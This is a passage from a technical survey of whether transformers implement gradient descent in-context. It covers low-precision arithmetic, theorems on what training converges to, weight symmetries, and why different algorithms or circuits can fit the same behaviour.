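Proofs of this kind use exact real numbers, but computers round. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Rounding matters for the softmax repair because the useful signal is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The table repeats the last example for several values of ε. The right-hand column rounds the head's output to bfloat16 before subtracting 0.5 and dividing by ε.

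| ε | Prediction with exact arithmetic | Prediction after rounding to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.142 | −1.141 |
| 0.1 | −1.495 | −1.504 |
| 0.01 | −1.500 | −1.563 |
| 0.001 | −1.500 | −1.953 |
| 0.0001 | −1.500 | 0 |

With exact arithmetic, a smaller ε always gives a better prediction, but in bfloat16 the prediction gets worse once ε falls below 0.1. At ε = 0.0001, the head's output rounds to exactly 0.5 and the signal disappears.

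A rough calculation, dropping all constants, illustrates the best accuracy to expect in general. The approximation error is about ε, and dividing by ε magnifies the number format's relative rounding error, u, to about u/ε. The sum ε + u/ε is smallest when ε equals √u, where it comes to 2√u. This gives an error of around 0.1 for bfloat16, where u is 2⁻⁸, and around 0.0005 for float32, where u is 2⁻²⁴. The table does better than this because its two scores are symmetric around zero, which removes the main part of the approximation error.

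The error may also be smaller in real systems, because the routines that compute attention often accumulate sums at higher precision and round only at the end. Paired heads lower the approximation error to about ε², which would bring the total error in bfloat16 down to a few percent. A gradient step with that much error is noisy but still recognizable. It is therefore plausible that a network could imitate gradient descent at low precision, but a claim that a 16-bit network follows it closely over many layers would need direct measurement.

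Hagiwara's least-squares construction is more fragile. With 20 examples and an R of 400, its first attention layer has to produce the entries 20 and −20, with a correction of roughly 0.002 added to the −20. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding removes the correction. The layer normalization that follows works correctly only if the entries add up to exactly zero. Without the correction, it distorts the averages of the inputs and targets by amounts comparable to the averages themselves.

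### How precision changes what transformers can compute

Theorists treat precision as a resource, like the number of layers. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, the number of bits usually grows with the logarithm of the input length n. Telling n positions apart takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 for a million tokens, although a network can spread these bits over several coordinates.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, determined exactly what several levels of precision allow. They consider transformers with a fixed number of layers and extra filler tokens after the input, which give the network room for more parallel computation. They compare these with Boolean circuits of fixed depth, in which the number of gates grows no faster than a power of n:

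- With a fixed number of bits, the transformers can compute exactly what circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can, a class known as AC⁰.
- With logarithmically many bits, they match TC⁰, which adds gates that test whether the number of active inputs exceeds a threshold.
- Increasing the precision further, up to any power of n, adds nothing.

The form of attention makes no difference to these results, and neither does the width, provided the network can tell its positions apart.

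The difference between the two classes matters for gradient descent because a gradient step averages over examples. Suppose every input is 1 and every target is 0 or 1. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, one step sets W to the fraction of targets that are 1. Deciding whether W is above one half is the majority function. By a classical theorem, AC⁰ circuits can't compute this function for inputs of every length, and neither can a transformer with fixed depth and a fixed number of bits. The transformer could still estimate the fraction well enough for most prompts, since the theorem concerns exact answers at unlimited length.

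Unlimited precision is a much stronger assumption, because a single activation could then store an arbitrarily long message in its digits. When precision is limited, one bit of it can determine whether any suitable weights exist. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a single head and scalar values that checks whether two m-bit strings are equal. With the paper's input format, this task requires m/2 bits of precision, rounded up, and that much is enough. For 16-bit strings, suitable weights exist at 8 bits of precision but not at 7.

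But low precision doesn't have to prevent complicated computation. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) give explicit weights for standard softmax transformers that simulate any Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer, up to a chosen number of steps. The number of layers and the width grow with the logarithm of that limit. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

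The method works because it allows only three activation values, −1, 0 and 1. After each attention layer, an MLP moves any value within ¼ of one of these back to it exactly, so rounding errors can't build up. This doesn't suit Proposition 1, because its errors and predictions can take any value and the MLP would need to grow with the number of permitted values. A network could instead write each number in binary and do digital arithmetic, since a Turing machine can run gradient descent. Such a network would not resemble Proposition 1, and in this construction it would write out intermediate tokens, so the computation would take many forward passes.

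To see which resource matters in training, Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a step-by-step Sudoku solver. Networks with six layers did badly on long solutions when the training data included solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations had almost no effect. The result concerns only one task, but it suggests that precision is not always what limits a trained network. Brösamle and Eckstein also stress that their theorems don't show that training can find the weights.

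### Combining the repairs

For regression prompts, three of the assumptions are fairly harmless. An extra layer can bring inputs and targets together, softmax removes the need for a fixed number of examples, and a construction with stored coefficients works with a causal mask. Assuming exact arithmetic is harmless only if approximate steps are good enough. The result depends much more on linear attention, which makes a single layer equal to a gradient step on a linear model, and on numerical inputs and targets, which give that model something to fit.

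The repairs also require different attention scores. A copying head needs large scores, so that nearly all the weight falls on one token, while a head that imitates linear attention needs scores close to zero. One transformer can contain both kinds of head, but training would have to produce both in the right order. Handling a mask also requires extra coordinates and a final multiplication.

This weakens von Oswald and colleagues' argument from simplicity, because the simplicity belongs to the idealized version of their construction. A version for a standard language model would need more parts, and its weights would not have the pattern of a few nonzero blocks that makes Proposition 1 easy to recognize.

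## Theorems about what training finds

A weight construction doesn't show whether training would find those weights. For a few small networks, researchers have proved theorems about this, which vary in strength. An optimality theorem identifies the weights with the lowest possible training loss, but training might get stuck before it reaches them. A critical-point theorem identifies weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero, so training could stop there, but it could also go elsewhere. Only a convergence theorem proves that training from a given start ends at particular weights.

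Most of these theorems concern linear attention and regression prompts. They also assume that training uses the exact average loss over all possible prompts, as if the network could train on infinitely many.

### The best single layer takes one gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that any single linear-attention layer with the lowest possible loss gives exactly the prediction of one gradient step from zero, with one particular learning rate. They assumed that each prompt has its own linear rule, that the rule's coefficients and the entries of the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that the targets contain random noise. The weights in Proposition 1 give the same prediction when they use that learning rate, so they also achieve the lowest possible loss.

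The proof works because such a layer can extract very little from a prompt. It uses the examples only through sums of products of two entries: two input entries, an input entry and a target, or a target with itself. It forms the coefficients of a linear rule from these sums and applies the rule to the query. The best possible coefficients are those of ridge regression. Mahankali and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's coefficients and the ridge coefficients. The layer can't match ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix, so it can do no better than the closest approximation to the ridge coefficients that it can form from these sums.

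Two symmetries of the data determine how close that is. If every target changes sign, the prompt is just as likely, and its ridge coefficients change sign too. Sums that stay the same under this change therefore don't help on average, which leaves only Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of each input times its target. Rotating all the inputs also produces an equally likely prompt, so the layer gains nothing by treating some directions differently. The best coefficients are then a single number times Σ yᵢxᵢ. This is a gradient step from zero, and the number sets the learning rate.

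A few averages of the data, called moments, determine the best rate. Suppose each input is a single number and there is no noise. If the rule is y = wx and s is the average of the N squared inputs in the prompt, one gradient step with rate η gives the coefficient ηsw. The expected squared error is smallest when η = E[s]/E[s²], where E denotes the average over prompts. For standard normal inputs, E[s] is 1 and E[s²] is 1 + 2/N, so the best rate is N/(N + 2), or 0.5 for two examples and 0.91 for twenty. With d numbers per input, it is N/(N + d + 1).

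The single layer takes a gradient step because that is the best it can do, but it still predicts poorly. Without noise, its error after N examples with d numbers per input is (d + 1)/(N + d + 1), on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. For the task of Garg and colleagues, where d is 20, the error is 0.34 after 40 examples. Their 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006.

Another theorem by Mahankali and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the linear rules with nonlinear functions, such as randomly drawn neural networks, requiring only that the distribution of functions stay the same under rotation and change of sign. The best layer still takes one gradient step on the loss of a linear model, even though no linear model fits the data. They suggest the architecture prevents the layer from using more complicated structure in the targets. So in this case the inner objective,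 the squared error of a linear fit, reflects the limits of the layer more than the task.

### How the weights adapt to the inputs

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, and their covariance matrix describes this variation. Ordinary gradient descent makes slow progress in directions where the inputs vary little. Preconditioned gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying each step by a fixed matrix, the preconditioner, which rescales the step by different amounts in different directions.

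Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for inputs with uneven variance, a single layer with the lowest loss takes one preconditioned step. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, the best preconditioner multiplies the step by

1 / (λ + (λ + T)/N)

where T is the total variance over all directions. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With very many examples, the factors approach 0.25 and 1, the inverse of the covariance. With ten examples they are 0.20 and 0.63, and with two they are 0.12 and 0.25. When examples are few, they are a less reliable guide, and the best layer takes smaller and more even steps.

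The exact preconditioner also depends on how the rules' coefficients are drawn. Ahn and colleagues draw them evenly in all directions. Mahankali and colleagues make them larger in directions where the inputs vary less. With that choice, the best preconditioner is exactly proportional to the inverse covariance of the inputs for any number of examples.

In both cases the weights store facts about the training inputs, and the layer cannot update them for a new prompt. As with the rescaled prompts in the worked example, doubling the inputs makes a roughly correct prediction about four times too large. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows that the layer still predicts well with new rules, noisy targets and unusual queries, but not when the distribution of the example inputs changes. Training on prompts with many different covariances didn't fix the problem. Larger softmax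 transformers were more robust in the paper's experiments, so the single-layer theory does not fully describe them.

### Convergence for one layer

The same paper proves that gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches weights with the lowest possible loss. The optimality results don't establish this convergence, and it isn't obvious, because the prediction depends on a product of two weight matrices, which makes the loss non-convex. The paper also gives a formula for the weights that gradient flow reaches. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, these are the weights of Proposition 1 with the learning rate N/(N + d + 1), up to a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged.

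Training tunes the learning rate to the length of the training prompts. For example, a layer trained on prompts of 40 examples with 20 numbers per input learns a rate of 40/61. Even with unlimited examples at test time, its prediction approaches only 66% of the correct answer, while least squares is exact with 20 noise-free examples.

The theorem also requires special starting weights. They are all zero except in the blocks that Proposition 1 uses, and the two matrices have to be small and balanced in size. A network with these weights already takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, with an arbitrary preconditioner, so training has to find a good preconditioner but doesn't have to discover gradient descent. The paper leaves other random starting weights to future work.

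The optimality theorem of Mahankali and colleagues partly fills this gap. It covers all possible weights, so if training from an ordinary initialization reached the lowest loss in their setting, the trained network would have to implement a gradient step. No one has proved that training from such an initialization reaches that loss.

### Several layers

The theorems get weaker as layers are added. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues identify the best weights only after fixing most of them at the values in Proposition 1. They restrict the rest to one symmetric matrix per layer and assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions. The best network then takes two gradient steps with a separate rate for each coordinate. But they also prove that every network of this restricted form runs preconditioned gradient descent, one step per layer. Since the theorem compares only gradient methods,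 it can't show that training would lead to gradient descent rather than something else.

For deeper networks, they prove that at certain critical points the network runs preconditioned gradient descent. With fewer restrictions on the weights, they find a critical point at which the layers also transform the inputs, which speeds up the later steps. Neither result rules out other critical points with a lower loss. As Mahankali and colleagues point out, the proofs show that the gradient can be made arbitrarily small at weights of this form, but not that it is ever exactly zero.

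In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved a convergence theorem for several steps of gradient descent by using a looped transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly and so has only one set of weights to train. They let two parts of the weights vary, a preconditioner and a vector that mixes the inputs into the targets. In the best network, the vector is zero and the preconditioner is close to the inverse covariance, so L loops perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

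This optimality theorem needs extremely long prompts. The number of examples N has to satisfy

8Ld²/√N ≤ 1/2^(2L)

For two loops, N must be at least about ten billion with 20 numbers per input, and at least 65,536 even with one. These minimums come from the method of proof, and the conclusion may well hold for much shorter prompts.

To prove convergence, Gatmiry and colleagues also fix the extra vector at zero and assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions. They show that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is well above its minimum, so gradient flow cannot stall early and ends close to the best preconditioner. As in the two-layer theorem of Ahn and colleagues, any network of this form already runs gradient descent in its forward pass before training starts.

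### A softmax layer trained to copy a gradient step

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, May 2026) gives a result for softmax attention and classification. The paper uses targets yᵢ of 1 and −1 and combines each example into one vector, zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. A final token stores a vector of coefficients θ, which the layer has to improve. The loss is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ) over the examples, which is small when θ classifies them correctly by a wide margin.

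With this loss, one softmax head can exactly perform a step of normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the loss. The gradient is a sum of the vectors zᵢ weighted by exp(−θ·zᵢ), and the loss is an average of the same exponentials. Dividing the gradient by the loss therefore weights each zᵢ by the softmax of the scores −θ·zᵢ.

Zhang and Cao then analyzed the training of such a layer with all weights starting at zero. They proved that gradient descent converges to weights that perform the normalized step if the number of examples is at least of order d². The training target was the result of one ordinary gradient step on the examples, so the theorem does not show that an optimizer emerges from training on predictions.

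They emphasize that the layer learns a different algorithm from its teacher. This is nearly unavoidable for a softmax layer, because its output is always a weighted average. The difference is also small on the training data. When d is large, the loss at a random starting θ is almost the same for every prompt. Dividing by the loss therefore mainly changes the learning rate, and the trained layer's learning rate cancels that change.

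Zhang and Cao get a network that takes many steps by applying the trained layer repeatedly, which is their design choice rather than something the layer learned. They prove that the network's coefficients then approach the widest-margin classifier, even when the inputs come from other distributions in a broad class.

### When the data decide the algorithm

Language models are trained to predict the next token in sequences that aren't divided into examples and queries. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that this training also produces a gradient-based optimizer in the forward pass, as a by-product. Under this hypothesis, the network builds a small model of the current sequence and improves it as more tokens arrive.

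Whether one layer of causally masked linear attention learns to perform gradient descent depends on the training data. Suppose each sequence follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, with a new matrix W for every sequence. If the data distribution meets a certain condition, training by gradient flow provably produces a layer that estimates W with one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error, then applies the estimate to the last vector. If the condition fails, the trained layer generally does not take an ordinary gradient step.

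A layer that does take the step may still fail to learn the rule, unless the data also satisfy a stronger condition on their moments. Suppose each vector is a single number and the rule multiplies it by w, which is either 1 or −1. Every number in a sequence that starts at a then has size |a|. One gradient step from zero estimates the coefficient as ηa²w, which is correct for every sequence only if they all have the same size. If sizes 1 and 2 are equally common, the best η is about 0.26, and the layer predicts 26% of the right value for the smaller sequences and 105% for the larger ones. Making the sequences longer doesn't reduce these errors.

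The number of iterations during training can also affect which algorithm the network learns, even when the training loss is already as low as possible. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, study a linear transformer that applies the same layer k times to estimate a rule's coefficients. They assume unlimited examples and a restricted form for the weights. In training, the inputs of each prompt have one of two variances. For every even k, the best weights have a training loss of exactly zero.

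These weights don't quite perform gradient descent. If the two variances are 1 and 3, two gradient steps with a learning rate of ½ reach three quarters of the correct coefficients in both cases. The trained network can get both exactly right by making its estimates a third larger. But for inputs with a variance of 2, gradient descent at this rate is already exact, so the same adjustment makes the answer a third too large. With four steps the excess is 7%, and with eight it is 0.4%.

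As k grows, the adjustment shrinks and the best weights approach those of a gradient-descent solver that works for any variance. The difference can't be seen in the training loss. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches the best weights. Xue and colleagues ran a related experiment, training looped transformers to follow a chain of references through a sequence. Accuracy on familiar kinds of input was close to 100% with two loops, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds kept rising until about 44 loops. This result supports the general effect, but the experiment didn't test whether those networks use gradient descent.

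### Weights that exist but are hard to reach

The proof for a single layer relied on data so symmetric that almost every term vanished. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a task that is harder to work with. Each example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. These probabilities are the same for every sequence in a prompt, and a single linear-attention layer has to predict the last symbol of a new sequence.

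The layer's weights affect its output only through certain combinations of products. Ding and colleagues treat each combination as a free variable, which makes the training problem convex, with a single solution that they can write down. Recovering actual weights from that solution is difficult. With inputs of length 4, only 25 weights must match 60 combinations. They prove that finding such weights is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for all sizes of the problem.

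The theorem concerns recovering weights from the solution of the enlarged problem, and weights that match that solution may not exist. It does not show that training is hard in the sense of finding the layer's own best weights. In Gaussian regression, the corresponding solution is mostly zeros, so the equations separate and are easy to solve by hand. Ding and colleagues also report that additional layers helped in practice. On sequences with three possible symbols, trained one-layer networks were right 55% of the time and three-layer networks 98%.

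Training can fail to find weights that are proven to exist, even in a model with standard components. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. They proved that suitable weights exist for any vocabulary size, as long as the vectors have at least two entries. They then trained a transformer with 106 million parameters, not counting its embeddings, on 41 million tokens. It learned small vocabularies easily but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data.

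Godey and Artzi blame the failure to learn on the final layer, which turns a vector of 576 entries into a score for every symbol. During training, the error signal passes back through this layer and is compressed. They found that this removes 95 to 99% of the signal's size in several families of pretrained language models. They prove that some of the signal must be lost, but the failure to learn is an experimental result for one training budget. Language models with large vocabularies do learn to repeat tokens when trained on far more data.

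The order in which layers learn can also matter. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a transformer with one softmax head that has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. Suitable weights exist. They prove that three simplified ways of training can't find them for every choice of symbol:

- training only the attention weights,
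- training only the output layer,
- taking one gradient step on the attention weights and then training the output layer.

Part of the reason is that if the output layer treats all symbols alike, moving attention from one symbol to another changes nothing, so the gradient carries no information about where to attend. Training succeeds when it takes one step on the output layer, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output layer further. Ordinary training of both layers together also worked in experiments, with the output layer learning first. Theorists often split training into separate phases to make proofs possible, and these results show that the choice of phases can determine whether they prove that training succeeds or that it fails.

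Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, try to connect constructions to learnability more directly. They start with C-RASP, a small language for counting and comparing symbols, whose programs translate into transformer weights. Their theorem bounds the number of training examples needed to learn such a program, and the bound grows with the number of weights the construction must fix. This gives some support to the idea that simple constructions are easier to learn because a larger share of all weight settings implements them.

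The learner in this theorem, however, repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a finite set of values until the network fits every example, instead of using gradient descent. For a program that checks whether parentheses balance, the construction fixes at least 13,860 weights. With 256 possible values per weight, the bound requires about 7.7 million examples to get the error below 1%. But the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10^33,000 chance that a random draw succeeds, so nobody could run this procedure. As with parity, having enough examples doesn't mean that gradient descent will find the answer.

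### Which constructions have a training theorem

The table lists what the positive theorems prove and which weights they leave free. All the theorems except the one on logistic regression use linear attention.

| Source | Network | Free weights | What the theorem proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | One layer | All | The best weights take one gradient step |
| *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* | One layer | All, from a special start | Gradient flow reaches the best weights |
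| Ahn and colleagues | Two layers | One symmetric matrix per layer | The best weights take two gradient steps |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any number of layers | Restricted blocks | Some critical points run preconditioned descent |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | One layer, looped | A preconditioner | Gradient flow gets close to the best weights |
| Zhang and Cao | One softmax layer | All, from zero | Training on a gradient-step target reaches a normalized step |

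The one-layer construction in Proposition 1, with the learning rate or preconditioner that suits the data, comes closest to having a complete training theorem. The multi-layer version has such a theorem only if the layers share weights and already have the right form. None of these theorems shows that training reaches the constructions for ridge regression, the Lasso, Newton's iteration or choosing between algorithms.

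The strongest results are for the least expressive networks, probably because these networks can run fewer algorithms. A single linear-attention layer can compute so little that symmetry leaves only one number to determine. A deep transformer with softmax and MLPs can run many algorithms that do better than a few gradient steps, so proving what training finds would require showing why it leads to one of them. The multi-layer proofs avoid this problem by ruling out the alternatives in advance.

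In the theorems, every training prompt is a regression or classification problem, so a model can lower its loss only by learning from the examples in the prompt. In language-model pretraining, a model can also lower its loss in many other ways, such as by recalling facts and following grammar. Pretraining also uses finite data, random starting weights and optimizers that the proofs don't cover.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that the simple setting is still informative, citing a separate finding that common optimizers behave in much the same way on linear transformers trained for regression as on practical transformers trained on language. That finding is evidence about how quickly and smoothly the loss falls, but networks with similar loss curves can learn different algorithms.

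## Many weights and many algorithms for one behavior

A trained network may match gradient descent's predictions exactly on every tested prompt and still have weights that look nothing like those in Proposition 1. The weights could be a rearranged version of the same construction, with the same output on every input, which doesn't count against the claim that the network runs gradient descent. The network could also run a different algorithm that agrees with gradient descent on the tested prompts but disagrees on others, which does count against the claim.

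### Rearranging the weights of one layer

An attention layer uses its key and query matrices only through their product, which determines the score between any two tokens. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K, for example, leaves every score unchanged. Similarly, P and W_V affect what the layer adds to the residual stream only through their product. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, a layer therefore has to match Proposition 1 only in these two products.

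More thorough changes to the weights can also leave the scores the same. In the worked example, every key and query consists of a token's input, (x₁, x₂), followed by a zero. We could change the keys to (x₁ + x₂, x₂, 0) and the queries to (x₁, x₂ − x₁, 0). The keys of the two examples are then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the query for the input (1, 1) is (1, 0, 0). Both scores are still 1, and the scores for all other inputs stay the same. In general, we can multiply the key matrix by any invertible matrix C if we also multiply the query matrix by the inverse of C's transpose.

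The zeros in hand-written weights give still more freedom. Since the third entry of every query is zero, the third entry of the keys can be anything.

In linear attention, multiplying the key-query product by a number s and dividing P·W_V by s also leaves the output unchanged. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, proved that if two single layers have the same nonzero output on every input, their products are the same up to this rescaling, with one exception.

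The exception is when both products have rank one, meaning that each is a single column times a single row, as in Proposition 1 when inputs and targets are single numbers. In the toy prompt, which pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6 and then gives 4, the scores are 1 × 4 and 2 × 4 and the values are 3 and 6, apart from a sign. The weighted sum is 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 = 60. A layer that instead uses the targets as keys and the inputs as values gets the same sum, 12 × 1 + 24 × 2 = 60. With a learning rate of 0.2, both layers predict 6. The second layer still takes a gradient step, but its attention scores no longer measure how similar two inputs are.

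The four matrices in the worked example have 36 entries, but the two products have only 18, and the rescaling leaves 17 independent numbers. Only the last row of P·W_V affects the query's last entry, and that entry starts at zero, so half of the 18 entries don't affect the prediction on these prompts, though they would on other inputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish changes to the weights that preserve the output on every input from changes that preserve it only on some of the data.

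### How far a network's outputs determine its weights

Stacking layers adds another kind of freedom. An invertible matrix can transform the output of one layer if the next layer undoes the transformation. Henry and colleagues proved that, for almost all weights, a deep linear-attention network has no freedom beyond this, the mixing of keys and queries, and the rescaling. By their count, the function computed by a ten-layer network with vectors of width 100 depends on 109,990 independent numbers, although the network has 300,000 weights. (They combine P and W_V into one matrix, so each layer has three matrices.)

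Softmax rules out the rescaling because scaling up the scores makes the attention weights more uneven. For a single softmax layer, Henry and colleagues proved that the outputs determine both products exactly. They conjectured a similar result for deeper networks, which Konda (2026) proved for softmax and many similar functions in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. For almost all weights, the outputs determine the combined effect of all the value matrices and every layer's scores, expressed in terms of the original input.

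These quantities may be hard to recover in practice. Konda's proof uses nearly identical tokens, and each layer roughly cubes the small differences between them. If the tokens start 0.1 apart, the differences are around 10⁻³ after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. A layer's scores affect the average output by about the square of the differences that reach it, so the fourth layer's scores change it by around 10⁻⁵⁴. More varied tokens would give a stronger signal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could measure it.

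In exceptional cases, the information is missing altogether. If one layer turns all the tokens into the same vector, later layers' scores can't affect the output. As Konda notes, someone who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell whether those scores were all zero.

The order of the heads in a multi-head layer is also arbitrary, so a layer with 12 heads has 479 million equivalent orderings. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, for almost all weights, reordering heads and mixing within each head are the only ways to change the weights of a multi-head softmax layer without changing the function it computes.

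A network's design can reduce this freedom. Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so most mixing matrices no longer cancel. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones still do in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. For a head with 64-entry keys, the mixing of keys and queries has 4,096 degrees of freedom without rotary encoding and 64 with it.

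These theorems cover attention alone. Henry et al. and Konda also leave out the skip connections that carry the residual stream past each layer. Networks with MLPs are harder to analyze. Zhao et al. report that ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering neurons and rescaling their weights.

None of the attention rearrangements described here changes how a layer's output depends on the examples, so if one version performs a gradient step, they all do. Any comparison of a trained layer with Proposition 1 therefore has to use the matrix products and correct for scale, as von Oswald and colleagues did, because comparing the raw matrices could make a perfect match look like a mismatch. Mixing also replaces zeros in the weights with nonzero values, which matters for tests of weight sparsity, such as the one Shen and colleagues ran on the language model LLaMA.

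### Whether a larger set is easier to reach

If many weight settings compute the same function, training might be more likely to end at one of them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a general version of this idea, the volume hypothesis. It holds that, apart from the loss, the kind of network gradient descent produces depends mainly on how much of the space of possible weights each kind occupies.

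The rearrangements above don't favor gradient descent over other algorithms, because every attention head can mix its keys and queries in the same way, whichever algorithm it helps implement. An algorithm gains a volume advantage only if it leaves more of the network's weights free to vary, for example by not using some heads at all. This could favor simple constructions, for much the same reason as in the sample-size bound of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues.

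The evidence that volume predicts the result of training is mixed. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical weight setting does on new images, among the settings that classify every training image correctly. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical setting of their basic network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

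Gradient descent therefore found unusually good settings, especially when data were scarce, and volume alone would not have predicted them. The gap generally shrank with more data, so volume may be a better guide for networks trained on a lot of it. Pakman and colleagues measured only accuracy, on networks with at most about 152,000 weights, so their results don't show whether volume affects which algorithm a transformer learns.

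### Rival algorithms that agree on the data

A small change to the worked example produces two algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary prompt. The hidden rule is again W = (2, −1), with two examples, and gradient descent takes one step from zero, now with a learning rate of 2. Since the learning rate equals the number of examples, the resulting coefficients are the sum of each input times its target.

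With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the targets are 2 and −1, and the step gives

2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1)

This is exactly the least-squares answer. Least squares differs from a gradient step in correcting for unequal lengths and for overlap between inputs. Here the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles, so the two methods agree for every rule and every query.

If the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), they do overlap. The targets are 2 and 1, and the step gives

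2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1)

Least squares still gives (2, −1). For the query (0, 1), the gradient step predicts 1 and least squares predicts −1.

The table adds a cruder method, which copies the two targets, in order, and uses them as the coefficients.

| Method | Coefficients from (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Coefficients from (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Second prompt, query (0, 1) | Second prompt, query (1, 0) |
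|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Least squares | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| Copying the targets | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Even a million prompts with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would not show which method a network was using. One prompt with overlapping inputs and the query (0, 1) would separate least squares from the other two. An answer of 1 would fit both gradient descent and copying, and a second query, (1, 0), would be needed to separate them. Researchers therefore test regression networks on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs, but such a test rules out only the methods whose answers differ from the network's.

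Knowing the architecture also narrows the choice of algorithm. A network with only one linear-attention layer can't invert a matrix, so least squares is not a serious candidate for it.

Other candidate algorithms, such as least squares and gradient descent with enough steps, make the same predictions whenever the examples determine a single best rule. In those cases, only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses.

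### How much a construction should raise our confidence

Since several algorithms can fit the same data, it is tempting to favor the one with a known weight construction. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much support a construction provides. Let "possible" mean that some weights for an architecture implement a certain algorithm, and let "used" mean that a particular trained network of that architecture runs it. A network can't use an algorithm that is impossible for it, so "used" implies "possible". Bayes' rule then reduces to

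P(used | possible) = P(used) / P(possible)

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a network uses gradient descent. If they were already 91% sure that suitable weights exist, a construction raises their estimate only to 0.1/0.91, or 11%. If they were 50% sure that such weights exist, it raises their estimate to 20%.

The increase can be much larger. Someone who gave a 12% chance that suitable weights exist, and a 10% chance that the network uses them, should raise the second estimate to 83% after seeing the construction. But this person already believed that networks would very probably use gradient descent if they could, and the construction doesn't support that belief.

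A construction for a rival algorithm raises that algorithm's probability in the same way. Suppose someone gives gradient descent and Newton's iteration a 10% chance each of being what the trained network runs, thinks each is 50% likely to be possible, and treats the two possibilities as independent. A construction for gradient descent raises its chance to 20% and leaves Newton's iteration at 10%. A construction for Newton's iteration then raises its chance to 20% too, so the two are equally likely again.

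The formula applies directly only if the construction uses the same architecture as the trained network. A construction for linear attention with exact arithmetic should raise the estimate for a 16-bit softmax network less than a matching construction would.

The formula also assumes that a construction shows only that suitable weights exist. The simplicity of Proposition 1 could justify a larger increase, but only with separate evidence that training favors simple solutions.

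### Why looking inside may not settle it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce some behavior by itself. Even when they find one, other circuits may reproduce the behavior equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

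They also worked in the opposite direction. They took two different algorithms for XOR and searched the same network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they changed those neurons' activations by hand. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

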